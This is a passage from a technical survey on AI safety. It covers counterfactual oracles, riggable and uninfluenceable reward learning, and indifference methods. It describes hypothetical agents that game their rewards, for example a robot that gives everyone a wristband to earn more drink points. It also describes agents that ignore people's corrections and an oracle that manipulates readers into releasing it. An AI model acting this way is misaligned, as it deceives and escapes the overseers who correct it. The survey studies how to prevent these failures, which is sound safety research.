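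The best default policy may not be the one that influences people least. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to a recommender changing their preferences. If someone signs up to learn about jazz, a system that scores its suggestions by the tastes they would have had without it would serve them badly.

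The designer must also define the terms in the default policy. In the gridworld, "asking the mother" means entering a particular square. For a robot in a house, the designer has to decide whether a text message counts as asking, whether a recording of the mother's voice counts as an answer, and who counts as the mother if the child has a stepmother. Armstrong and colleagues note that fully defining many uninfluenceable reward functions could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for. A loose definition would give the agent the wrong goal, and a counterfactual agent may not let anyone correct that goal afterwards.

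### Corrections that the default would not have prompted

Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent may ignore an actual update if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Their gridworld becomes an example if the default policy is to stand still instead of visiting the user. The user corrects the settings only when the robot visits, so the counterfactual settings reward rocks for the whole episode. If the robot happens to pass the user on its way to a rock, the user corrects the actual settings, but the robot keeps collecting rocks, even though it may understand that the user wants diamonds.

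This conflicts with the main reason for learning rewards online, which is that people can close a loophole once they see the agent exploit it. For example, the owners who reward smiles may find their agent drugging people. Under a default policy that drugs nobody, they would never have seen the problem or excluded drugged smiles. Their actual correction is excellent evidence that they object to the drugs, but the agent's goal is still the function they would have written under the default policy, which counts every smile. Making the agent more intelligent won't help, because it would only predict the uncorrected function more accurately.

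Holtman's planning agent for an input terminal fails in a different way. It plans as if its current reward function will stay in force, but follows any replacement once people enter it. It would start by drugging people and stop when the owners typed in a correction. But it can't act on a correction before people enter it, even one it can easily foresee. A counterfactual learner with a suitable default can act in advance, as when the robot gathers diamonds before anyone has corrected its settings.

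Everitt and Hutter propose combining the two by adding their safeguard for faulty learning processes, which lets a user replace the process without the agent resisting. If the agent starts ignoring corrections, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function. Like Holtman's agent, the agent then follows updates as they arrive and no longer anticipates them. This works only if the user notices the problem in time and can still reach the controls.

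## Counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. A counterfactual oracle applies the idea of a default policy by describing the world in which nobody reads its answers. The oracle has no reward function to learn, since the designer scores each answer by how close it comes to what later happens. But if people read the answer and act on it, the oracle can influence the outcome that determines its score.

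### Answers that make themselves true

In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns from examples whose correct labels don't depend on its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a stock-price predictor for which this isn't true. The system predicts that a stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company quickly goes bankrupt, the prediction comes true, and the system gets full reward.

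Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worse case, in which at least one possible output would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if it escapes. Any oracle that maximises reward then gives that output, whatever the question. They grant that nobody knows how easily an answer can manipulate people, but they assume the worst because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one.

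Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate readers. It would also remove the incentive to give a useful answer, unless the reward depends on something other than a reader's reaction.

### The erasure design

Suppose an oracle is asked about a quantity F, such as a stock price in three months. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to hide a few of the oracle's answers at random and reward it only for those.

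1. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random process decides, with some small probability, whether an erasure event E occurs.
3. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle by a scoring rule S.

The reward is therefore

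R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

The scoring rule has to be proper, which means that the expected score is highest when o is the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g provides such a rule:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The score is the height at F of the tangent to the curve g at o. If F has mean m and the answer doesn't affect F, the expected score is the height of this tangent at m. Because g is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except at o, so the expected score is at most g(m), and the oracle reaches that maximum only by answering m. With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which is the usual penalty for squared error plus a term, F², that doesn't contain the answer.

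The oracle's expected reward is

E[R] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The answer can't change P(E), because the erasure is random. Nor can it change F when E occurs, because nobody reads it:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)

Since S is proper, the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative message under this scheme. If people read the message, the oracle has already received its 0 and shut down, and if the system erases it, the message is scored as a poor forecast. Everitt and colleagues show this in a diagram of the actual and counterfactual worlds, where the answer affects the actual world but only the counterfactual world affects the reward. The value that determines the score is therefore a fact about the environment that the oracle can discover but can't change, much like the correct reward function in an uninfluenceable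 process.

The derivation requires that the oracle have no control over the erasures. A score of −(F − o)² is never positive, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so and receive 0 instead. If the scores were positive, it would cause as many erasures as it could. The erasures must also be unrelated to F. If they happened only on quiet trading days, the oracle would learn to forecast F only for quiet days.

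Armstrong and O'Rourke show how the design can also ask for the most likely value of a variable and its probability. The oracle names a value x and a probability o, and the automated system scores o as a forecast of whether x occurs, using a function g that is increasing and convex. An honest probability o has an expected score of g(o), so the oracle does best by naming the most likely value. For example, if g(o) = o² and three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected scores for naming each with its honest probability are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

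### Predicting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the oracle's prediction, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers do read it, the prediction partly confirms itself, and the profit is

0.7 × (unread profit) + 0.6 × (prediction)

The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It predicted a company's profit from the company's number, and it learned only from erased episodes.

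Company 20's profit is 6 if nobody reads the oracle's prediction, so a fully trained counterfactual oracle predicts 6. Once people read this, the profit becomes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the prediction is wrong. A prediction o that stays true after publication has to satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the mean squared error separately for erased and published predictions. The error for erased predictions falls to zero during training. The error for published predictions does not, because the oracle predicts what profits would be if no one read its predictions, and readers change those profits. If the unread profit is u, a perfectly trained oracle predicts u, but the published profit is 1.3u by the formula, so the squared error is 0.09u². Averaged equally over the 26 companies, this is about 19, so the error for published predictions must level off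 at roughly that value, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 4 units of profit.

The experiment shows the design's drawback when people act on predictions, but not the danger the design is meant to prevent. Each company has only one self-consistent prediction, and an ordinary oracle that minimised squared error on published results would converge to it. For company 20, it would correctly predict 10.5.

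A different proper scoring rule brings the danger back. In erased episodes, F² − (F − o)² leads to the same answers as −(F − o)², because the oracle can't affect F², but it can affect F² when its prediction is published. For company 20, substituting F = 4.2 + 0.6o turns the score into 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps rising as o rises. An oracle that received this score for published predictions would exaggerate as much as it could, because the higher profits it caused would raise its score by more than its growing error lowered it.

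### What has to hold in an erased episode

An automated system scores the erased answers, which people never check, and the quality of the answers people do read depends on how well it scores them. Questions therefore have to be precise enough for a machine to score the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the scoring system receives the result.

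The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate, since it alone still receives the answer and controls the reward. An answer that exploited a bug in the scoring software would receive a higher reward than a good forecast. A system that compares two numbers can be exploited in fewer ways than one that interprets free text.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, for questions whose answers only people can judge. It must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read its choice and can reward it by their own judgement. The restriction makes escape unlikely, but the oracle's answers can still be self-fulfilling. Suppose it must name the company that will earn the most, and that naming a company has the same effect as publishing its unread profit. Company 1 would otherwise lead with 25, but publication raises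 a profit from 20 to 26, so naming any of the first six companies would make that company the leader. A counterfactual oracle would have to name company 1.

People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events of the two oracles. The useful answer is E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if neither prediction had any effect, but the first oracle's reward leads it to predict E(F | E₁). The two values differ if people usually read the second oracle's answer after erasing the first one's. For company 20, the second oracle predicts 6, and the first predicts nearly 7.8 because people usually read that 6.

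The problem gets worse if people consult both oracles at the same time and the oracles' answers are erased independently at random. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the other's. Each oracle therefore learns to predict a world that contains the other's prediction, and for company 20 both end up close to 10.5. In the stock-price example, both can predict that the stock will be worthless, because the other's published prediction would ruin the company. Both predictions are accurate, and together they form a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though neither oracle gains any reward from people reading its own answer.

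Using the same erasure event for every oracle solves this, since all the predictions then disappear together. Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a single event when one oracle answers several questions, and add up the scores. They also allow people to start another oracle once the previous one has shut down without an erasure. Competing companies with their own oracles would have to agree on a shared source of randomness.

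### Imaginary erasures and random training episodes

Holtman describes a version in which people can read every answer. The oracle learns a model of the world, then edits it so that people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. It calculates which answer would best predict events in this edited model and displays that answer in the real world. With this design, nobody has to keep an automated scoring system running.

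The drawback is that the oracle must predict how people respond to blank screens without having seen them do so. Holtman regards the random erasures in the original design as a kind of exploration that supplies this experience. A cleverer learning system might learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned as little about the present question from that answer as they would from a blank screen. The problem of the second oracle remains, because the people in the edited model might respond to a blank screen by consulting another system.

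Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the original design in more familiar terms. Erased episodes are training episodes, and in the others people use the system. Nobody reads the answer in a training episode, so the label is independent of it. The stock-price predictor violated this independence assumption.

A designer could get independent labels more simply by training on old data and then freezing the system. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why one might instead train continually on episodes chosen at random from current use. Training data should resemble the cases the system will meet, and such a sample resembles them best. In what he calls counterfactual oversight, people label a random selection of cases, chosen only after the system has made its decision, so the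 system has to treat every case as one that might be labeled. Wei Dai describes this as the counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people.

The design also depends on training producing an oracle that seeks only the reward for the present question, as the derivation of E(F | E) assumes. Although the scheme rewards accuracy in a single erased episode, a trained network might instead pursue something broader, such as low error over many episodes. It could then use the answers that people do read to make the world easier to predict, and score better in later erased episodes.

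### Questions for the Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that seeks reward and remove its incentive to manipulate. The research organisation LawZero is instead developing the Scientist AI, a system intended to make predictions while having no preferences about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability of statements from a fixed set of data. The data record most texts as claims that somebody made, not as facts, and training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its published predictions. If people later observe such effects, they can add them to the data for a new round of training, but only as ordinary observations.

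Even for a disinterested predictor, a question has to specify which world it is about. An early plan for the system, from 2025, let users ask how likely an event would be if the system's output had no influence, for instance because somebody deleted it immediately. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had discussed questions of this kind in 2023. As in Holtman's version, nobody has to delete anything. But if the system's data rule out the deletion, the condition has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined and no answer is more correct than any other. Actually deleting the output some of the time avoids this problem, because the condition then has a nonzero probability.

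Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a more basic objection. A counterfactual answer assumes that nobody reads it, but the person asking knows from the start that they will. If the outcome depends on what the asker comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The published error in the company experiment is an example, since the profit is 7.8 when investors read "6".

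The best defence of the counterfactual question is that people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Holtman points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the prediction and make it false. Suppose a flood has a 0.9 probability of drowning somebody if the residents hear no forecast. They will evacuate if the forecast is at least 0.5, which lowers the probability to 0.1. A counterfactual oracle gives 0.9, and this forecast is useful because the residents respond by leaving, which makes it wrong. An oracle that had to be right after publication couldn't give any number, because every forecast below 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.9 and every other forecast leads to 0.1.

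An asker can also name the action in the question, for example by asking how likely a drowning is if everyone evacuates, instead of relying on the answer to prompt the action. The erasure design can reward a good answer to this question only if people sometimes evacuate after an erasure, as with the medical treatment. Neither defence helps much when a company's founder asks about its prospects, because investors will react to the forecast itself and the founder wants to know what happens after they do.

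*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the system on a different counterfactual question, which asks how likely an event would be if the system were to answer q, for various values of q, even though it may give some other answer. Heitzig counts this proposal among those that ask only counterfactual questions. But this question still assumes that someone reads the answer, so the objection applies to it less well than to the question about a deleted answer. For company 20, the system would report that answering 6 leads to 7.8 and answering 10.5 leads to 10.5. No answer is rewarded for coming true, because the question supplies the answer to consider.

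This leaves the choice of which answer to publish. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention, an action whose effects the model can predict, and require that the published probability q satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here Q is the system's estimate of the probability of y given x, and "do" marks the intervention. The published answer must be one that the system would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If several answers meet this condition, a program outside the predictor selects one by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm. If none do, the program can publish one that comes as close as possible. In the flood example, the closest answer is 0.5, which is just high enough to make the residents leave and differs from the resulting probability by 0.4.

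### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers should influence people, since that is why people ask. The concern is how an oracle chooses among several self-consistent answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, the probability becomes 0.1, and the same is true of 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but any small departure from it leads towards 0.1 or 0.9. Whichever number the oracle reports, it sets the startup's chance of success, and the question gives no basis for choosing among them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer without regard to its consequences, for example by taking the one that commits to the least about the future.

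Heitzig turns this kind of suggestion into a definite rule by having the oracle report a set of values. The rule starts with a baseline, the probability that would result if the oracle declined to answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing the baseline. Next, it considers every set that can be formed from the values found so far and adds the probability that would result from announcing each set. It repeats this step until no new values appear, if necessary after adding the limits that the values approach.

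If f(C) is the probability that results from announcing the set C, the rule looks for the smallest C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A reader may act on any part of C, and the resulting probability will still lie in C. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, because adding values to C can only add to the reactions on the right-hand side. If people's reactions make no difference, C contains only the ordinary single answer. The rule fixes C in advance, so the oracle has no choice to make.

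If the oracle may report only intervals, the outcome changes continuously and never falls as the announced number rises, and a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the numbers in it, then the answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that one would reach by asking repeatedly and publishing each answer. For company 20, where the oracle predicts profits instead of probabilities, the repeated answers are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5, so the interval is 6 to 10.5. The flood example doesn't meet these conditions, but the general rule still gives the two values 0.1 and 0.9.

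| Approach | Answer for company 20 | Profit after publication | Answer for the flood | Probability after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasure (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | 6 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-consistent number (Bengio and colleagues) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.5, the nearest available | 0.1 |
| Smallest self-consistent set (Heitzig) | 6 to 10.5 | 7.8 to 10.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

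The set for the flood is correct, but it doesn't show the residents that 0.9 applies to staying and 0.1 to leaving. They would be better off with separate answers for the two actions.

The startup example also shows that a rule without discretion can still favour one outcome. Heitzig gives it a baseline of 0.4, which lies below the tipping point at 0.8, so repeated announcements drift down towards 0.1. The smallest set contains the values from 0.1 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although announcing either would have made it true. Heitzig offers a variant that starts from all the self-consistent numbers and gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but gives the founder very little information. The designer has to choose between the two rules before anyone asks about a particular startup, and Heitzig considers this much safer than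 leaving the choice to the oracle.

Heitzig presents the rule as a possible addition to the Scientist AI, for the step at which the outside program chooses between self-consistent answers. Both proposals depend on predicting how people would react to answers that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues and Heitzig both describe accurate prediction of this kind as an open problem, because only the answer that people actually receive produces an outcome that can correct the model. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect results, and adding those results to the training data. Random erasure requires predicting only how people react to receiving no answer, and every erasure actually produces that reaction.

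## What the properties cost in learning speed and human control

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erasures, so it learns slowly if they are rare.

### Paying for training signals with lost answers

If the system erases each answer with probability ε, one training signal takes 1/ε questions on average. At an ε of 1%, 1,000 signals take an average of 100,000 questions. In the test with 26 companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted the oracle's error against the number of erased episodes, not the number of questions, so their graph doesn't show how many questions the training required.

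Raising ε speeds up learning but destroys more answers. Suppose people will ask 10 million questions in all, and the oracle's answers are poor until it has received 1,000 signals.

| ε | Poor answers that people read | Answers erased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 10,000 | 1,009,000 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 100,000 | 199,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,009,000 |

If the oracle needs K signals and will be asked N questions in all, the total is lowest when ε is √(K/N), which is 1% here. A designer can do better by erasing often at first and rarely later, or by training the oracle beforehand on old questions with known outcomes. But the world changes, and Wei Dai warns that an oracle may perform very badly while it adjusts. If it needs another 1,000 signals to adjust, collecting them takes another 100,000 questions when ε is 1%.

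Grouping many questions under one erasure event doesn't increase the share of questions that get scored. With 100 questions per event, 100,000 questions make 1,000 events, and the system erases about ten of them. The oracle still gets about 1,000 scores, but from only ten occasions, which may not be typical.

The effect on learning speed is different when the training signal is a person's judgement. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that does what it predicts a person would say if consulted, and actually consults them about a decision with a probability of, say, 0.001%. At that rate, 1,000 judgements take 100 million decisions. No decision is lost, though, because the system acts on its prediction even when it consults the person, who can reply much later. Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the probability to zero. People who step in once a century may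 forget what they are supposed to do, and the system needs data. Similar systems can share that data, so a thousand machines would need to make only 100,000 decisions each to collect 1,000 judgements. A system that understands people well also needs fewer direct judgements. If it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict their objection to a plan that involves dropping them.

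### When free information has a negative value

Riggable learning has its own costs in data, because the agent may not want the data on offer. An ordinary Bayesian agent has no such problem. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) includes a short version of the result. If U(x) is the utility of choice x and i is what the agent might learn, then

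Σ_i P(i) · max_x E[U(x) | i] ≥ max_x E[U(x)]

After learning i, the agent can still make the choice that looked best without that information, so its best choice is then at least as good. Averaged over everything it might learn, the agent does at least as well as it would without the information.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists act-state independence among the theorem's conditions, which means that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. A riggable process violates this condition if the uncertain state is which reward function the agent will end up with. The agent also can't ignore what it learns, because the answer replaces the function it uses to score everything. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that, for a different kind of agent, free information can do harm when the agent has to act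 on it.

In the gridworld, the standard agent would have given up reward to avoid or obtain answers it could already predict. When it could predict that both parents would say "doctor", it valued not asking at 4.9 and asking at 0.7, so it would have given up as much as 4.2 points to avoid asking. When it could predict that the mother would say "banker", it valued asking her at 9.5 and not asking at 4.9, so it would have given up as much as 4.6 points, in addition to walking to her, to get her answer. The counterfactual agent would have given up nothing in either case.

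Good's guarantee holds again when the learning process is uninfluenceable. The reward function is then a fact about the environment, so the agent can hear an answer, keep its old plan and expect the same score as before. This assumes that asking changes nothing else and that no possible reward function penalizes it.

Unriggability alone doesn't stop an agent from refusing information about its task, even when learning it carries no penalty. Suppose the chess agent can't swap its reward functions but can decline to read its instructions. If it declines, it still sees which side it plays, but it keeps the starting average of ½R_White + ½R_Black, which gives a reward of ½ however the game ends. Against an opponent it beats one time in five, reading the instructions gives an expected reward of only 0.2 (ignoring draws), so the agent doesn't read them. The process is still unriggable because the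 average reward function is the same whether or not the agent reads them.

Riggable learning also rules out Q-learning. The alternative in Armstrong's *Reward function learning* is to judge each action by the whole episode, which usually makes training noisier. Both kinds of process therefore need a lot of data, but a designer can work out beforehand how much more data erasure will require, whereas the amount of feedback a riggable agent seeks depends on what it expects that feedback to be.

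### Why control at run time invites rigging

A more serious cost concerns human control. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process "will almost certainly be riggable". They state this without a proof, but the simplest case needs only a line of algebra. Suppose a person chooses between two reward functions, R₁ and R₀, during the episode, and the agent adopts the choice. If the person chooses R₁ with probability p when the agent follows policy π, and with probability p′ when it follows π′, the average reward functions differ by

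D(π, π′) = (p − p′)(R₁ − R₀)

R₁ and R₀ are different functions, so this is zero only if p = p′. The process is therefore riggable if any two policies lead to different probabilities for the person's choice. But designers wanted online feedback so that a person could watch the agent and correct what they dislike, which makes p depend on the policy.

One exception is when the person has decided before the agent starts and nothing the agent does can change that decision. In a version of Armstrong's world of pizzas and mud, the robot's owner sits in a box, having already chosen cooking or washing, and the robot enters the box to find out which. This process is unriggable, but it becomes riggable if the owner could see a burnt pizza and choose washing instead.

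The odds can also stay fixed because the choice has nothing to do with the agent or the task. Armstrong adds an infant who answers at random and sits closer to the robot than the adult. The robot obeys whichever of them it asks first, and each is as likely to say "cook" as "wash". The process is therefore unriggable, but the robot asks the infant because doing so saves a step.

A designer can also use algebra to cancel each shift in the average, though this may produce negative weights. Another option is to use the choice the person would have made under a default policy, but the agent may then ignore the choice they actually make. None of these exceptions lets a person watch the agent, change their mind and have the agent take that change into account.

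### The robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for a way to avoid this in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An indifference method adjusts an agent's rewards so that the agent gains nothing by making some event more or less likely. Their example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink.

Half the people who arrive are adults, and the robot judges correctly from appearance whether someone is an adult two times in three. At the door, it can give the person a wristband, refuse one, or check their ID at a penalty of 1 point. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will. The human corrects any mistake, and the robot loses 1 point for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where serving a drink earns 1 point if the customer has a wristband and loses 1 point if not.

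The designers want the robot to give wristbands only to people who look adult. Under this policy, the robot loses 1/300 of a point per person in penalties (a 1/3 chance of a mistake times a 1/100 chance of a check). Half the people get wristbands, so it gains 1/2 a point per person from drinks, for a total of 149/300, or about 0.50. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it loses 1/200 in penalties and gains 199/200 from drinks, for a total of 0.99. It therefore gives everyone a wristband.

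Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy, the policy counterfactual, applies the default-policy construction to a single event. The robot's reward for serving now depends on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked IDs, rather than on whether they actually have one. Always checking would be a bad policy because it loses a point per person, but the robot never has to follow it. Under that policy only adults get wristbands, so the expected reward for serving a drink is the probability that the customer is an adult minus the probability that they aren't. For someone who looks adult, that is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 with or without a wristband, so handing out extra wristbands brings only penalties.

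The drawback is that people can no longer use the wristband to control the robot. Suppose a manager takes the wristband off a drunken adult to stop the bar from serving him. The robot still treats him as an adult who would have passed an ID check, so it serves him.

### Keeping the wristband in charge

The causal counterfactual is meant for cases like this, in which people want the actual event to steer the agent. Let X be the event that someone has a wristband, R₁ the reward function that favors serving them and R₀ the one that penalizes it. The designer picks two further events, Y₁ and Y₀, which the agent can't make more or less likely, and sets the reward to

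I_{Y₁} · R₁ + I_{Y₀} · R₀

where each I is the probability of that event given the history. Three conditions apply:

- The probability of Y₁ may never exceed the lowest probability of X that any policy could bring about from that point. The same goes for Y₀ and the absence of X.
- Y₁ must be independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
- At least one of Y₁ and Y₀ must always remain possible.

In the concert example, Y₁ is "a human checked this person's ID and it was valid", and Y₀ is "a human checked and found no valid ID". In both cases the human decides who has a wristband, whatever the robot did at the door.

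By Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 11, the agent acts to maximise R₁ once X is certain to hold whatever it does, and R₀ once X is certain not to hold. If X is certain, the probability of its absence is zero, so by the first condition the probability of Y₀ becomes zero and stays there, leaving only the term with R₁. Because Y₁ and R₁ are independent, the expected value of that term is the probability of Y₁ times the expected value of R₁. The agent can't change the probability of Y₁, which is above zero by the third condition, so it can increase the term only by raising the expected value of R₁.

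At the bar, the robot therefore serves people with wristbands and refuses everyone else. If the designer's model also includes managers who remove wristbands, the conditions require the robot to stop serving the drunken adult. At the door, the robot can't affect its expected income from drinks, so its choices depend only on penalties and ID checks.

The table gives the robot's expected total per person, assuming that it then serves drinks in whatever way scores best.

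| Reward for serving drinks | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the actual wristband | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.0017 | 0 |

This robot is indifferent, but not necessarily honest. If the designer removed the penalty for mistakes, the causal counterfactual would give the robot no reason to prefer one way of handing out wristbands to another. It might arbitrarily give them to everyone, and would then serve everyone. The wristbands determine whom the robot serves, so the design needs something besides the causal counterfactual to keep them accurate.

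### What the 1% does to the signal

The totals in the last row are small because the robot's serving reward now comes only from people whom a human has checked. Suppose someone looked adult, got a wristband and still has it. An adult keeps the wristband whether or not a human checks, but a teenager keeps it only if no human does. The probability that this person is an adult whom a human has checked is therefore

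(2/3 × 1/100) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 99/100) = 2/299

Serving this customer a drink was worth 1 point to the original robot and is worth 2/299, or about 0.0067, to the new one. The new robot still prefers to serve, because the reward is positive. But if pouring a drink also subtracted 0.01 points for effort, only the original robot would serve this customer.

The designer can fix this by multiplying the serving rewards by 100. The expected total for the intended policy is then 149/300 again, and the robot still gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands. But the rewards become lopsided, because serving someone is worth 100 points if the robot learns from a correction that the person is an adult whom a human has checked.

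Learning is harder for a robot that works by trial and error than for the one in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, which can calculate the figure of 2/299 itself. If the venue instead based the reward on the human checkers' records, only about one in 150 of these drinks would produce a reward, and 1,000 rewards would take about 150,000 drinks. Erasure requires extra samples in the same way, because both methods use what Armstrong and O'Rourke call effective disbelief. They prove that if an agent's reward is constant whenever some event happens, and the agent can't affect the event's probability, it acts as if the event were impossible. A counterfactual oracle always gets 0 when people read its answer, so it acts as if nobody ever will. Likewise, if the robot can get rewards only when a human checks, it behaves as if a human always did.

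In both designs, the agent must not be able to tell which cases count. If the robot learns that the checker has gone home, Y₁ and Y₀ both become impossible. This breaks the third condition, and the robot becomes indifferent to whom it serves. The random labelling in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* also depends on the agent being unable to tell which cases count.

Another indifference method leaves the rewards at full strength. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a one-time correction equal to the future reward it would have received under its old reward function minus the future reward it expects under the new one. Giving out extra wristbands raises the reward it expects from serving drinks but lowers the correction by the same amount, so at the door it considers only the reward for assessing people correctly. At the bar it has already received the correction,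 and serving a drink to someone with a wristband earns a full point. This method allows the reward function to change partway through an episode, but the correction depends on the robot's estimate of its own future reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the robot would lose nothing by deleting the correction. They would prefer an agent that actively helps people improve its rewards, which indifference doesn't provide.

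### How much rigging is a little?

Since people will want to change their minds while an agent is running, a designer might settle for a learning process that is only slightly riggable. Armstrong suggested in 2018 that a little rigging might be worth accepting in exchange for other good qualities, and that measuring and controlling it would be a good subject for research. Armstrong and colleagues later asked whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, though neither text defines "almost".

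The process is riggable whenever the difference D isn't zero, but D compares only average reward functions. In the earlier coin example with four reward functions, D was zero and the agent still chose an action that was at least 1 point worse under all four. A safer measure than D is δ, the largest amount of probability that the agent can move from some reward functions to others by changing its policy.

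With this measure, the proof of Proposition 6 also gives a limit on the damage. Suppose the optimal policy is sure to do worse than some other policy, by at least m points under every reward function. Let g(R) be the best score that the optimal policy could get under R. The value of the optimal policy is at most the average of g over the functions it leads the agent to learn. The value of the other policy is at least m plus the average of g over the functions learned under that policy. Since the optimal policy has the higher value, or at least an equal one, m can't exceed the difference between the two averages. If B is the gap between the highest and lowest values of g, that difference is at most δB, so

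m ≤ δB

For the child choosing a career, B is 9, and the limits match the earlier results. The limit is 9 points under ξ3, where δ is 1, and 0.9 points with odds of 0.6 and 0.5, where δ is 0.1. A small δ is therefore reassuring only if the possible reward functions aren't too far apart. The limit also covers only sure losses, so in the chess game the agent still swaps and loses on purpose even though δ is zero.

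If each of 50 leading questions moves the probability of an answer by 0.01, the agent may be able to move it by 0.5 in total. A designer therefore has to measure δ over whole policies rather than one question at a time.

New information can also raise δ, as the father's diary did, which is why *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes unriggable but influenceable processes as unstable. In the parents' example, the child's power to rig the result is the difference between the probabilities of μ_BD and μ_DB, the two environments in which the parents disagree. The sum of these probabilities, which is 1/2 under ξ2, is a more cautious measure that allows for new information, because the difference can't exceed it on average, whatever diaries the child might find. If the parents disagreed in only 2% of cases, rigging would gain the child at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 points on average,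 even with the best possible information.

Nobody has a list of environments that would give these probabilities for real people. A tester can compare people's choices under different policies, but this gives only a lower bound on δ, because a more capable agent may find a policy that shifts those choices further.

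## When the agent changes the people who give feedback

An agent can shift people's choices by distorting what they report, as with a leading question, or by changing what they want. Uninfluenceability works well against distorted reports, because the person still has a preference for the agent to discover. But if the agent can change the preference itself, there may be no fixed preference to learn. Suppose a listener will come to love jazz if a recommender plays jazz, and rock if it plays rock. "What the listener loves" then has no single value in that environment, just as no fact about μ_BD determined the right career. The designer can restore a single value by defining the target as what the listener loved at the start, or as what they would have loved without the recommender. Both versions satisfy Definition 2, but they can give different answers.

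### Reward functions that change during the episode

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- a set S of states of the outside world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states, each covering whatever affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences;
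- a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each R_θ can score any step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state, so a person can object now to something they would enjoy later. The model does not specify which function should score which step, so the designer adds a rule U that gives every complete history one score. The problem then reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward function on histories, much as every learning process reduces to R^ρ.

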